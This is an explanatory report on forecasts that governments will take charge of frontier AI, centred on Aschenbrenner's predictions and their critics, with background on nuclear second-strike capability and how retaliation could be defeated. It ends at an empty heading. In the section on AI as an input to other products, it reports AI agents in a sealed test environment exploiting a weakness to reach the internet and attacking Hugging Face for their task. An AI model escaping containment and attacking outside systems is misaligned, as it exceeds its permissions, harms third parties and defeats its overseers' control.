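# Whether frontier AI could become a national-security project, and what that would mean for nuclear deterrence

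## Nuclear retaliation and state control of technology: the background

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few private companies now build these systems. Some writers expect governments to take charge of the work for military ends, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that the US government would do so by 2027 or 2028. Some also expect such a project to produce technology that would let one state destroy or disable another's nuclear forces.

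Few other military effects of AI would matter as much as a nuclear-armed state losing its ability to retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that runs a podcast. They argued that even a state with a large technological lead has to temper its demands on a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival can hit back. If the rival lost that ability, the leading state would no longer face this limit.

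### How deterrence by retaliation works

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an act by persuading it that the act would bring too much harm in return or is too unlikely to succeed. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of harm. A nuclear-armed state threatens to answer an attack with a nuclear strike, and the threat works if a potential attacker believes that the state would retaliate and that the damage would outweigh any gain from attacking. Roughly, if an attacker would gain G by striking first, expects retaliation with probability q and would then suffer damage D, it has reason to strike only if G is greater than q × D. Nuclear weapons make D so large that an attack makes no sense even when q is well below one.

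Deterrence therefore depends on the force that would survive an attack. Strategists call the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage "second-strike capability". For example, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that Britain has about 225 warheads, with about 40 of them at sea on a single submarine at any given time. A surprise attack that destroyed every other British warhead would leave those 40, each with a yield of about 100 kilotons, more than six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A state with 2,000 warheads would have a weaker second-strike capability if its enemy could find and strike them all at once.

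Strategists have never agreed on how much damage is "unacceptable." Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, set the figure at a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Sisson (2021), in *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence*, set a much lower bar, counting the ability to land even one nuclear weapon on the attacker's territory as sufficient. The choice of standard affects later claims about AI and deterrence, because a first strike that left the victim with five usable warheads would have succeeded by McNamara's standard but failed by Sisson's.

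Deterrence also requires each nuclear-armed rival to be confident that the other can take a first strike and still respond, as Sisson stressed. Strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear state has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for new weapons, lasts only as long as that confidence does. A government that begins to doubt its own forces, even mistakenly, has reason to build more of them, spread them out or prepare to fire them sooner.

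Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours the conventional view, held by theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, that disputes between states with secure second strikes depend less on who has more weapons or money than on who cares more and will run the greater risk. The US economy is some fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the US has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Russian leaders consider vital.

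### How nuclear forces survive

Sisson distinguishes two ways that states can help their nuclear weapons survive an attack, which are defending them and hiding them. States defend weapons with hardened silos, dispersal and rapid launch, and hide them by keeping them mobile or carrying them on submarines deep in the ocean.

A hardened silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds one missile. An attacker knows where the silo is, so the missile survives only if the incoming warhead misses or the attacker runs short of accurate warheads. Silo missiles became less likely to survive once a single attacking missile could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. If each of those missiles also carried ten warheads, the attacker would destroy a hundred warheads by using ten, which gives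 it a strong incentive to strike first. The United States has cut each of its silo missiles to one warhead. An attacker now has to use at least one warhead for each one it destroys, and 400 or more to destroy the whole American silo force.

The other way to save a missile in a silo is to fire it before the attack lands, a practice called launch on warning. The United States and Russia have long kept missiles on high alert for this purpose, and they own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and Korda count on high alert worldwide. Russia's published 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use on receipt of reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*). China appears to be moving the same way. The US Defense Department said in 2025 that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile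 within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Launch on warning gives leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is real, so Russia and the United States look for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor before they authorise a launch.

Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry and fire a nuclear missile. Their crews keep them moving and hide them under netting and bridges or in tunnels. Russia and China both rely on them. The United States does not because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not accept nuclear missiles driving past their towns. Russia has stationed Peresvet lasers with at least five of its mobile missile divisions to cover their movements, and Kristensen and colleagues think one of the lasers' roles may be to blind spy satellites.

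Ballistic-missile submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic sensing, and most strategists regard them as the safest part of any arsenal that has them. Britain keeps at least one on patrol at all times, but delays in refitting its ageing submarines have lengthened a typical patrol from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days in recent years.

Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so commanders can protect them by scattering them among many airfields or sending them up on warning. Commanders can also recall bombers after takeoff, which they cannot do with missiles after launch. Russia spread many of its bombers across three additional bases during 2025, and Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian bombers the same year.

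The table gives the estimates of Kristensen and Korda for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Warheads in military stockpile | Of these, deployed | Missile submarines | Silo launchers | Mobile launchers | Nuclear-capable aircraft | Launch on warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14 | 400 | None | 65 bombers | Yes |
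| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13 | 52, plus part of a further 272 | The rest of the 272 | 60 bombers | Yes |
| China | 620 | About 34 | 6 | 343, many perhaps still empty | 132 intercontinental; 300 of shorter range, about a third with a nuclear role | 20 bombers | In development |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 4 | None | None | None | No |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 | None | None | 50 fighters | No |

The 272 Russian missiles listed are of two types, Topol-M and Yars. Russia places both in silos and on trucks, and the estimate doesn't separate the silo-based missiles from the truck-mounted ones. The American aircraft listed are all heavy bombers; the United States also has about 200 nuclear bombs for shorter-range fighters. The submarine totals overstate the number at sea because every navy has boats in refit: one of four in both Britain and France, about two in Russia, and two or more in the United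 States. Britain and France have no land-based missiles to save by launching on warning.

China's arsenal is changing fastest. Most of its silos are in three new fields, with room for up to 320 launchers, which the Federation of American Scientists and other groups revealed in 2021. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles there, though no public evidence shows that they carry nuclear warheads. For decades China kept a small arsenal and stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and most of the warheads are still in storage. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the strategy as "assured retaliation", which means being able to survive a first strike and then retaliate. The build-up is therefore some evidence that having more weapons is still useful as insurance against a first strike. Sisson predicted in 2021 that better surveillance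 would push states with small arsenals to build more weapons and disperse them, because a state that fears an enemy can find most of its launchers will want more of them.

All these figures are estimates, and they are getting harder to check. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) records that Britain stopped publishing its operational numbers in 2021, the United States and Russia stopped exchanging public data on deployed forces in 2023, and France stopped disclosing its numbers in early 2026. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Most public counts also come from the same small group of researchers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Russia's figure has one outside check, a US Strategic Command estimate of approximately 4,600 warheads in March 2026, which is close to the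 4,400 in the table.

### Three ways to defeat retaliation

A retaliatory strike can reach its target only if weapons survive, an order reaches them, and the missiles get past the attacker's defences. Lalwani said in the 80,000 Hours interview that an attacker could try to prevent this by destroying the weapons, cutting the command network, or intercepting the missiles that remain.

A counterforce attack aims to destroy the enemy's weapons and command system rather than its cities. If it leaves the enemy unable to retaliate effectively, strategists call it a disarming or "splendid" first strike. To carry out such a strike, the attacker has to know where the enemy's submarines and mobile launchers are, as well as its silos.

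The nuclear command network, often abbreviated NC3, consists of the sensors, command posts and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order a response. A submarine that survives an attack is of little use to its government if no valid order arrives, so states prepare for communications to fail. One Russian missile regiment, at Yurya, carries no nuclear weapons, and Kristensen and colleagues believe that its missiles serve as a backup means of transmitting launch codes. Russia's doctrine also allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on infrastructure whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response, so an attempt to disable the network could itself lead to nuclear war.

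Interception has the weakest record of the three. The United States has worked on defences against strategic missiles for decades, and Sisson judged that, as of 2021, it had a limited ability to stop a small number of missiles under prescribed conditions. Russian leaders nevertheless see American missile defence as a real future threat to their ability to retaliate, and Kristensen and colleagues list this belief among the motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation.

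The effects of these methods multiply. If a state begins with N warheads, a share s survives the first strike, a share c of those receives a launch order and a share p of those gets through the defences, the number that lands is N × s × c × p. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads. A first strike that destroys 90 per cent leaves 100, disrupted communications that stop half of those leave 50, and a defence that intercepts 80 per cent of the remainder lets 10 through. Although none of these capabilities is close to perfect, together they stop 99 per cent of the warheads. Ten warheads landing on ten cities would still be the worst disaster in the attacker's history. The formula also makes the attack look more dependable than it would be, because it treats the shares as known in advance, and in practice the attacker would have to guess all of them.

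New technology can raise or lower these shares. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, argue that better sensors, small satellites and machine learning could together allow persistent tracking of mobile launchers and submarines. The same advances could make command networks more resilient by replacing a handful of vulnerable communication and early-warning satellites with large constellations that are much harder to disable.

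### From procurement to state ownership

Governments have long shaped military technology, and nuclear weapons are the strongest modern example. Fetter and Sankaran trace computers for weapon design, long-range rockets, naval reactors, surveillance satellites and an early version of the Internet to the demands of the nuclear competition. But government involvement can take very different forms, and a forecast that the state will "take over" AI means little unless the forecaster specifies which one. These forms can be ordered by how much the state decides.

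Procurement is at the light end of state control. The state buys what a company offers, perhaps with modifications, and the company still chooses its own products and other customers. Mandatory testing and security rules go further. The company still decides what to build, but it must satisfy an official examiner before it sells, or protect its designs and vet its staff to a state standard. Civil aircraft and nuclear power stations already work under such rules. Under compelled production, the state starts to direct output. The US Defense Production Act of 1950, for instance, allows the president to make firms accept defence orders and put them ahead of commercial ones.

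A contractor consortium is a larger step. Several private firms pool their staff and facilities in a joint programme, and the government sets its goals, secrecy rules and schedule, but shareholders still own the firms. Under outright state ownership, the government owns the laboratories, the equipment and the product, and the researchers work for the government or for managers it hires.

In this report, a national-security project means AI development whose goals, secrecy and use the state directs for defence, whoever formally owns the laboratories. The term covers state ownership and consortia under government direction. It excludes ordinary procurement, as well as testing and security rules, because a regulator can forbid a product without choosing its purpose. Whether compelled production counts depends on how much of a company's work the orders take up.

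Boeing and Lockheed show why ownership is a poor measure of state control. Boeing built the Minuteman III missile in American silos, and Lockheed builds the Trident missile that American and British submarines carry. Both are private companies with shareholders, and the formal relationship is procurement, but the armed forces specify the missile, classify its design, pay for its development and decide on its use. Such a missile programme therefore belongs near the consortium on the scale, while Boeing's airliner business stays at the regulated, commercial end. An AI developer would find it harder to separate military from commercial work, because the same general-purpose model can draft sales letters and analyse radar data.

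The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, came close to full state control. The US Army took charge in 1942 and put an engineer officer, Leslie Groves, in command. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion at the time. The government owned the plants and everything they produced, but it hired others to run them: DuPont operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The first test took place in July 1945, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the project to a civilian commission and gave the government a monopoly on the ownership of fissile material.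 Even this standard example of a state project therefore combined public ownership with private management. The project also began with no commercial atomic industry to absorb, whereas a frontier AI project would have to start from existing companies that already have customers.

### Two separate questions

The claim that frontier AI will become a national-security project could be true or false independently of the claim that what the project produced would undo nuclear deterrence, though writers on this subject often treat the two as one. For example, a government might take full control of its AI laboratories and get better logistics, intelligence analysis and cyber tools from them, while enemy submarines stayed as hard to find as before.

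Deterrence could also weaken without a national AI project. Fetter and Sankaran point out that commercial demand now drives much of the relevant progress in space. The private company Planet operates more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites that photograph the entire Earth every day at a resolution of four metres. It also sells sharper images from a second constellation that passes over a given target about six times a day. This coverage is enough to worry the commander of a mobile missile regiment, even though no government has nationalised Planet. Signs that governments are tightening their hold on AI companies are therefore weak evidence about whether a second strike would survive, and technical findings about submarines or launchers are no better for predicting who will control the laboratories.

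## The case that governments will take charge of frontier AI

The best-known forecast of a state takeover comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the long essay he published in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI fired him. He predicted a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. He expected superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people, to follow by 2030.

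### From alarm to a government project

Aschenbrenner's account starts with startling progress that people outside the field can see. He expected that in 2025 or 2026, AI would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, developers would have trained models on computing clusters costing over $100 billion, and AI agents would be taking over software engineering and other office work. He thought fewer and fewer scientists, executives and officials would then be able to dismiss AGI as remote.

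He also expected a shock that would turn unease into action. It might be a demonstration, such as an AI system helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading American laboratories, which he thought fairly likely to be a major part of the trigger. He predicted that officials in the Pentagon and Congress would start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that the work would begin between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity.

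Aschenbrenner cites two episodes in which the US government moved late and then very fast. In 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard. Officials did little at first, and Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research. The full-scale bomb effort began only in December 1941. In early 2020, many officials played down Covid, but within a few weeks the country shut down and Congress approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP.

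These cases show that a slow start does not rule out a crash programme. They also make the forecast hard to test before its deadline, because government inaction in 2026 would fit Aschenbrenner's account and the view that no project is coming equally well. Covid supports only part of his case. The government spent heavily on vaccines, but the companies that made them stayed private and sold it the doses under contract.

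Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable, but his argument doesn't support so strong a claim. For the project to happen, AI must keep improving quickly, a consensus must form, a shock must arrive, and officials must choose a project over something milder. If each of these had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent. He could fairly reply that many different shocks would be enough. But officials who took a shock seriously might still respond with regulation. Against that possibility, he mostly argues that regulation would fail, which doesn't show that officials wouldn't choose it.

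### Why he thinks private laboratories cannot stay in control

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive. He thinks the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it, and that it could turn out well or badly. But in much of the chapter he argues that the government should be in charge. Those arguments support his prediction only to the extent that officials come to accept them and can act on them. A reader could accept them all and still doubt that Congress would pass the necessary laws. A reader could also expect the project to happen and dread the prospect.

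He starts from the military consequences, arguing that by the early 2030s superintelligence would probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete and the armed forces would have to replace it. The most urgent work would be defence against new threats, including superhuman hacking, engineered pathogens and a possible first strike on US nuclear forces. He concludes that AI development would be a defence project, whoever nominally owned it.

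He also objects to a chief executive or nonprofit board having sole command of what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence. He thinks an executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and would not need the cooperation of the company's staff because AI would have taken over most of their work. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments, while the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories failed their first test. This is a serious argument for lawful public authority, but AI that can replace a company's staff could also replace the officers who might resist a rogue president.

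Aschenbrenner worries about the theft of model weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training a model. Anyone who copies the weights has the system. He thinks a private company probably cannot protect them against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Protection would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, work in secure government facilities, and physical defence of the data centres. He thinks this alone makes a government project necessary. But protecting the weights seems to require less than that, because a state can impose security rules and lend its intelligence agencies' help while the company still decides what to build.

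On safety, he argues that competing companies may rush ahead when they ought to slow down. He imagines a laboratory whose tests give ambiguous results about whether it can control its next system. It must decide whether to delay training for three months, just as new intelligence suggests that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He thinks regulators, who are used to spending years on evaluations and standards, could not make such high-pressure decisions every week, so he wants a chain of command closer to that of a war. He admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent, but he thinks leaving frontier AI to start-ups would be worse.

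His last reason is diplomatic. He wants a US-led coalition to stay ahead of authoritarian states and then stop other governments and terrorist groups from building dangerous systems. One precedent he draws on is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' atomic work and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Another is the bargain behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in this case would mean sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that gave up their own projects. A government is clearly better placed to do this than a company, which cannot sign or enforce a treaty.

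### Contractors in a joint venture

Aschenbrenner thinks the arrangement would probably resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the cloud-computing companies, the AI laboratories and the government. He does not expect the army to employ AI researchers directly, though he allows that it might. The laboratories would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would fund the project. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the senior officials, because the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice president.

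The project Aschenbrenner describes would be a contractor consortium, which falls between procurement and state ownership, and it would count as a national-security project. He points out that it would leave far more in private hands than the nuclear weapons programme does, because no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. He also expects a civilian industry to follow after the dangerous period, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in its 707 airliner.

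But he sometimes states the prediction loosely, as when he says only that the national security state will become "very heavily involved" in one form or another. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, are a step towards that, but they leave the companies in charge of their own research. His more specific prediction of a merger, a secure site and money from Congress is the one worth testing.

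### His predictions against events

By December 2026, the deadline for the project had not passed, but several of the earlier predictions could be checked. Stephen Witt of the *New Yorker*, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), credits Aschenbrenner with a run of correct predictions about technology and business. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counted eight technical and infrastructure predictions that had come true by May 2026 and eight others that had failed. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of the major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade in importance, as clearly wrong.

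None of this is a careful audit. AI probably wrote more than 30 per cent of the scorecard's text, according to its author, and Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Anthropic's model Claude do the substantive grading. The main predictions on the path to a government project came out as follows.

| Prediction | Aschenbrenner's date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks | 2025–26 | True, according to Witt |
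| Spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defence budget | 2027 | True, according to Witt |
| Chinese spies target AI companies | By 2027 | True, according to Witt |
| AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | $60 billion at best in March, according to Harris |
| Laboratories merge, Congress spends trillions, democracies form a coalition | 2027–28 | None by May, according to Dubach |

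Aschenbrenner has predicted technology better than politics, and his forecast of a government project is a political one. His skill at extending trends in computing power is weak evidence that he can predict what Congress will do. But Dubach was too quick to mark the predictions about the merger and the spending as failures, since Aschenbrenner gave them until 2027 or 2028.

Events since May have moved away from a merger. Goble recounts in *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty* that Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, for a total of about $81 billion. The new shareholders would expect a say, or compensation, if a state project absorbed the company.

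The alarm he predicted is easier to find. In November, *Defense One* published Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, on experts who think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

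That is close to the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner had in mind. The companies asked for regulation the same day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed compulsory audits, official evaluators inside the laboratories, a pause of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to build the next, and government power to block training or release. Under such rules, companies would still choose what to build, but the government could veto their choices. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September, Congress had not passed even one such rule.

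Espionage has not produced a takeover either. Savage Minds' *Big Tech and Democracy* says NBC reported in November 2026 that the chip maker Nvidia was investigating its chief executive's ties to an alleged Chinese spy. The allegation is unproven and concerns a chip company, not a theft from an AI laboratory, so it is a weak test of whether espionage would lead to a takeover. Even so, Common Dreams' *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism* says President Trump responded by pressing Nvidia's board to reinstate the executive. The shares then rose by nearly 30 per cent, adding about $1 trillion. That implies Nvidia is worth a little over $4 trillion, well short of the $10 trillion companies that Aschenbrenner had expected by about this time.

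Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund that has bet heavily on AI. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* summarises his letter to its investors of 24 November 2026, in which he forecast that Claude would automate 95 per cent of Anthropic's research by November 2027 and that Anthropic and OpenAI could together earn more than $1 trillion in 2027. Companies earning that much could still be defence contractors, but the forecast is harder to reconcile with a merged laboratory that puts military work first. In the published excerpts, he mentions the government as a possible source of a "regulatory ban" that would stop superintelligence from arriving in 2028.

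### Other people who want more state control

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, made a similar proposal out of concern about China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, which contained 32 recommendations on topics ranging from import duties to biotechnology.

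The commission's proposals were milder than the Manhattan Project comparison suggests. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. These measures fall between procurement and compelled production. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a news summary from the day of publication, notes that the commission stressed partnership with business but gave no specific investment strategy. The Obsolete Newsletter complained that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The vote shows that a bipartisan group could endorse such a programme in 2024. But the commission can only advise, and Congress had not supplied the trillions by the time of Dubach's count.

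Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believes that an elected government should have authority over unelected companies, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He expressed this view while answering questions from the public on X, a session described in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026). In late February 2026, the Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic, which had sought guarantees that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and OpenAI had signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government, though he also called the treatment of Anthropic an extremely scary precedent.

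Altman was much more hesitant about whether the government might nationalise AI. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he said he had thought about it but that it did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", and that close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important. So he accepts much of Aschenbrenner's argument about lawful authority, but not his forecast. Altman was also defending a Pentagon contract at the time, which gave him a commercial reason to stress deference to the state.

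On the left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership to break the power of the companies' owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not be allowed to hold. Some readers thought he was proposing to bail the companies out, so three days later he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He called the matter a "sovereignty question" and named the Defense Production Act as the way for the government to prevail.

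Ackerman had worked out the legal side a year earlier in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter, Forever Wars. He expected the AI investment bubble to burst and the companies to ask for rescue on grounds of national security. The government could then use the Defense Production Act to set contract prices just short of confiscation, or put the companies into receivership. He conceded that the act might not allow outright nationalisation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and in 1953 Congress let the president's power to requisition property under the act lapse. Ackerman wanted Congress to restore that power. The Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay just compensation for private property taken for public use.

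Ackerman argues that if executives say AI is vital to national security, the public can hold them to it and conclude that AI is too important to leave with them. He can make this argument without believing the industry's claims about its technology. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, go further and dismiss AGI as a fanciful goal. They want the government to step in if the two companies fail financially. Public laboratories would develop the models, and regulated utilities would run the computers. The companies had not failed by late 2026, and in November investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the expected price range.

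Public ownership can also be much more limited than this. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June, in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to the government owning part of the AI companies. A shareholding would give the public some of the profits, but would not by itself let the state decide what the laboratories build.

### Which premises the arguments share

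Everyone who wants or expects a government takeover must assume that frontier AI is so important that ordinary property rights should not, or will not, determine who controls it, that ordinary regulation will fall short, and that the government has the money, legal power and skill to direct the work. Altman clearly accepts only the first of these. The government's skill is the hardest to establish. Aschenbrenner admits he has doubts about it, and Schneier and Sanders would cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels and let those who objected leave, so a public laboratory could lose many of the people who make it valuable.

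Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that AGI is imminent, and the commission's assumes at least that AGI is close enough to race for. The arguments of Ackerman and of Schneier and Sanders don't require AGI to be near. Rivalry with China is central to the commission's case and to much of Aschenbrenner's, while the left-wing proposals would stand even if China had no AI industry. Only Aschenbrenner relies heavily on the theft of model weights. A sudden crisis matters both to his timetable, where it is a security scare, and to the left-wing plans, where it is a financial crash.

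These differences affect how strongly each camp's position supports the forecast of a national-security project. Schneier and Sanders want open, transparent models and scientific cooperation, and Ackerman hopes public control could help turn the surveillance and AI industry away from military work. If they got their way, the state would own frontier AI without directing it for defence. Their proposals therefore don't support Aschenbrenner's prediction, although they could help bring it about. For example, if Congress restored the power to requisition property in order to curb the companies' owners, a later president could use the same power to build a weapons programme.

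## The case that they will not, or should not

Critics of Aschenbrenner's forecast make two independent claims: that the US government probably won't set up a national AI project, and that it shouldn't.

### AI as an input to other products

Aschenbrenner reasons that AI will decide wars, so the state will take charge of it. The same reasoning would have led someone in 1900 to predict a state takeover of electricity. Electricity gave the countries that had it an enormous advantage, and every factory that makes tanks or missiles runs on it. Yet the US government never ran a Manhattan Project for electricity, and private companies still generate most of the American supply. Steel, explosives and computing have similar histories. The internet began as a Defense Department programme, but universities did most of the work, and it was neither very expensive nor very secret.

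Armed forces keep their advantage in such technologies by guarding the last few steps of production. A rival can buy steel and electricity as easily as the maker of the B-2 stealth bomber can, but it cannot build a B-2 without the blueprints and the engineers who understand them. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the state controls far more of the production chain.

As a general-purpose technology, AI may be more like electricity than a bomb. A model is of little use for planning an air campaign until the air force gives it maps, intelligence reports and access to military software, which the air force already knows how to keep secret. The air force could buy the same model as a hospital or a bank and still have a planning system that no rival could copy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly argues that AI policy should not rest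 on the nuclear comparison, because a general-purpose technology differs too much from nuclear technology.

This argument's comparison with electricity is weaker for cyber operations than for most other military work, because the armed forces may have to add very little to a model before it is useful for hacking. Rebecca Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) describes an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents in a sealed computing environment. The agents exploited a weakness to reach the internet, then attacked the company Hugging Face to get information that would help with their task. They needed no secret military data to do this. To hunt submarines, even a brilliant model would need sensors in the ocean.

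### Stolen models and secret algorithms

People who find Aschenbrenner's forecast plausible reply that AI has a choke point, a step so difficult that whoever controls it controls the technology. Enriching uranium is one such step for nuclear weapons, and training a frontier model is the equivalent for AI. Training takes advanced chips and a computing cluster that Aschenbrenner expects to cost $100 billion. Adapting the finished model to a particular job is much easier, and start-ups have done it with a few engineers in a few months. Unlike a steel industry, a trained model can be stolen by copying its weights, and a rival that did so would have only the easier work left.

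Secret algorithms create a similar problem. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, a $100 billion training run costs $10 billion, and a rival that learns the method needs only a tenth of the hardware. Researchers know these methods, which is one reason Aschenbrenner expects the state to take an interest in the researchers themselves. US export controls on advanced chips suggest that officials already treat computing hardware as a choke point.

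This is a good argument for much tighter security, but a thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model on a large scale. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that the US government could supply or require strong security at several companies. A single project would give spies fewer systems to attack and would have more money to protect them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it sooner and harder, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to infiltrate. Forethought admits that it has no special expertise in security, and that perhaps only a single project could protect model weights well enough.

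A government that wanted control might also act too late, because officials may not notice what AI can do until many others can build similar systems. If the first AI system that alarms them can also do AI research, and many companies already own enough chips to build something similar, closing the leading laboratory might delay the others by only a year or so. If AI instead replaces many office workers some years before it can improve itself, governments would have time to take control of the largest data centres.

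### Private money and gradual control

In *Soft Nationalization*, a paper from the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expect the government to gain control of AI gradually. They call descriptions of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive", citing the industry's more than $1 trillion in private funding. As security worries grow, they expect officials to adopt one policy tool after another until the line between regulation and nationalisation blurs, with full nationalisation only as a last resort. They stress that this is a prediction, not a recommendation.

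Owning the AI companies might give the government little that it could not get by other means. Officials mainly want a say over uses that affect security, such as hacking and weapons design, and want to keep the technology from China. They could have both while the companies kept selling software to everyone else. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) judges that the United States is already moving this way, though it has not tried total nationalisation.

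Soft nationalisation is hard to test as a forecast because almost any new rule would seem to confirm it. Cheng and Katzke reject Aschenbrenner's prediction of a merged laboratory, but their view is close to his looser prediction that the national security state will become heavily involved. The two views differ on whether the government will end up choosing what the companies build. Testing and security rules could accumulate for years without giving the government that control, or a president could gain it quickly with a few large compulsory orders.

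The amount of money involved makes a sudden takeover harder. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of US GDP. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion a year, and at that rate the government would need more than eight years to spend $1 trillion. The economic historian Adam Tooze sees private finance as the main difference between the Manhattan Project and AI. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) points out that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock-market crash. Many investors now have their savings in AI, and a president would have to weigh the risk of a crash before absorbing the companies. But the state can direct work without ending private profit. In a *Financial Times* column, Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and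 1996, much of which went to private contractors.

Rising costs could push the companies to merge even without a government order. Forethought thinks higher costs would probably lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to just one. If n projects share AGI's total revenue R equally and each costs C, they can all cover their costs as long as R is at least n × C. With revenue of $600 billion and costs of $200 billion each, three could survive. Running one project instead of three would save $400 billion, but competition might produce enough innovation to justify the extra cost, and antitrust law discourages monopolies.

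### What the atomic comparison leaves out

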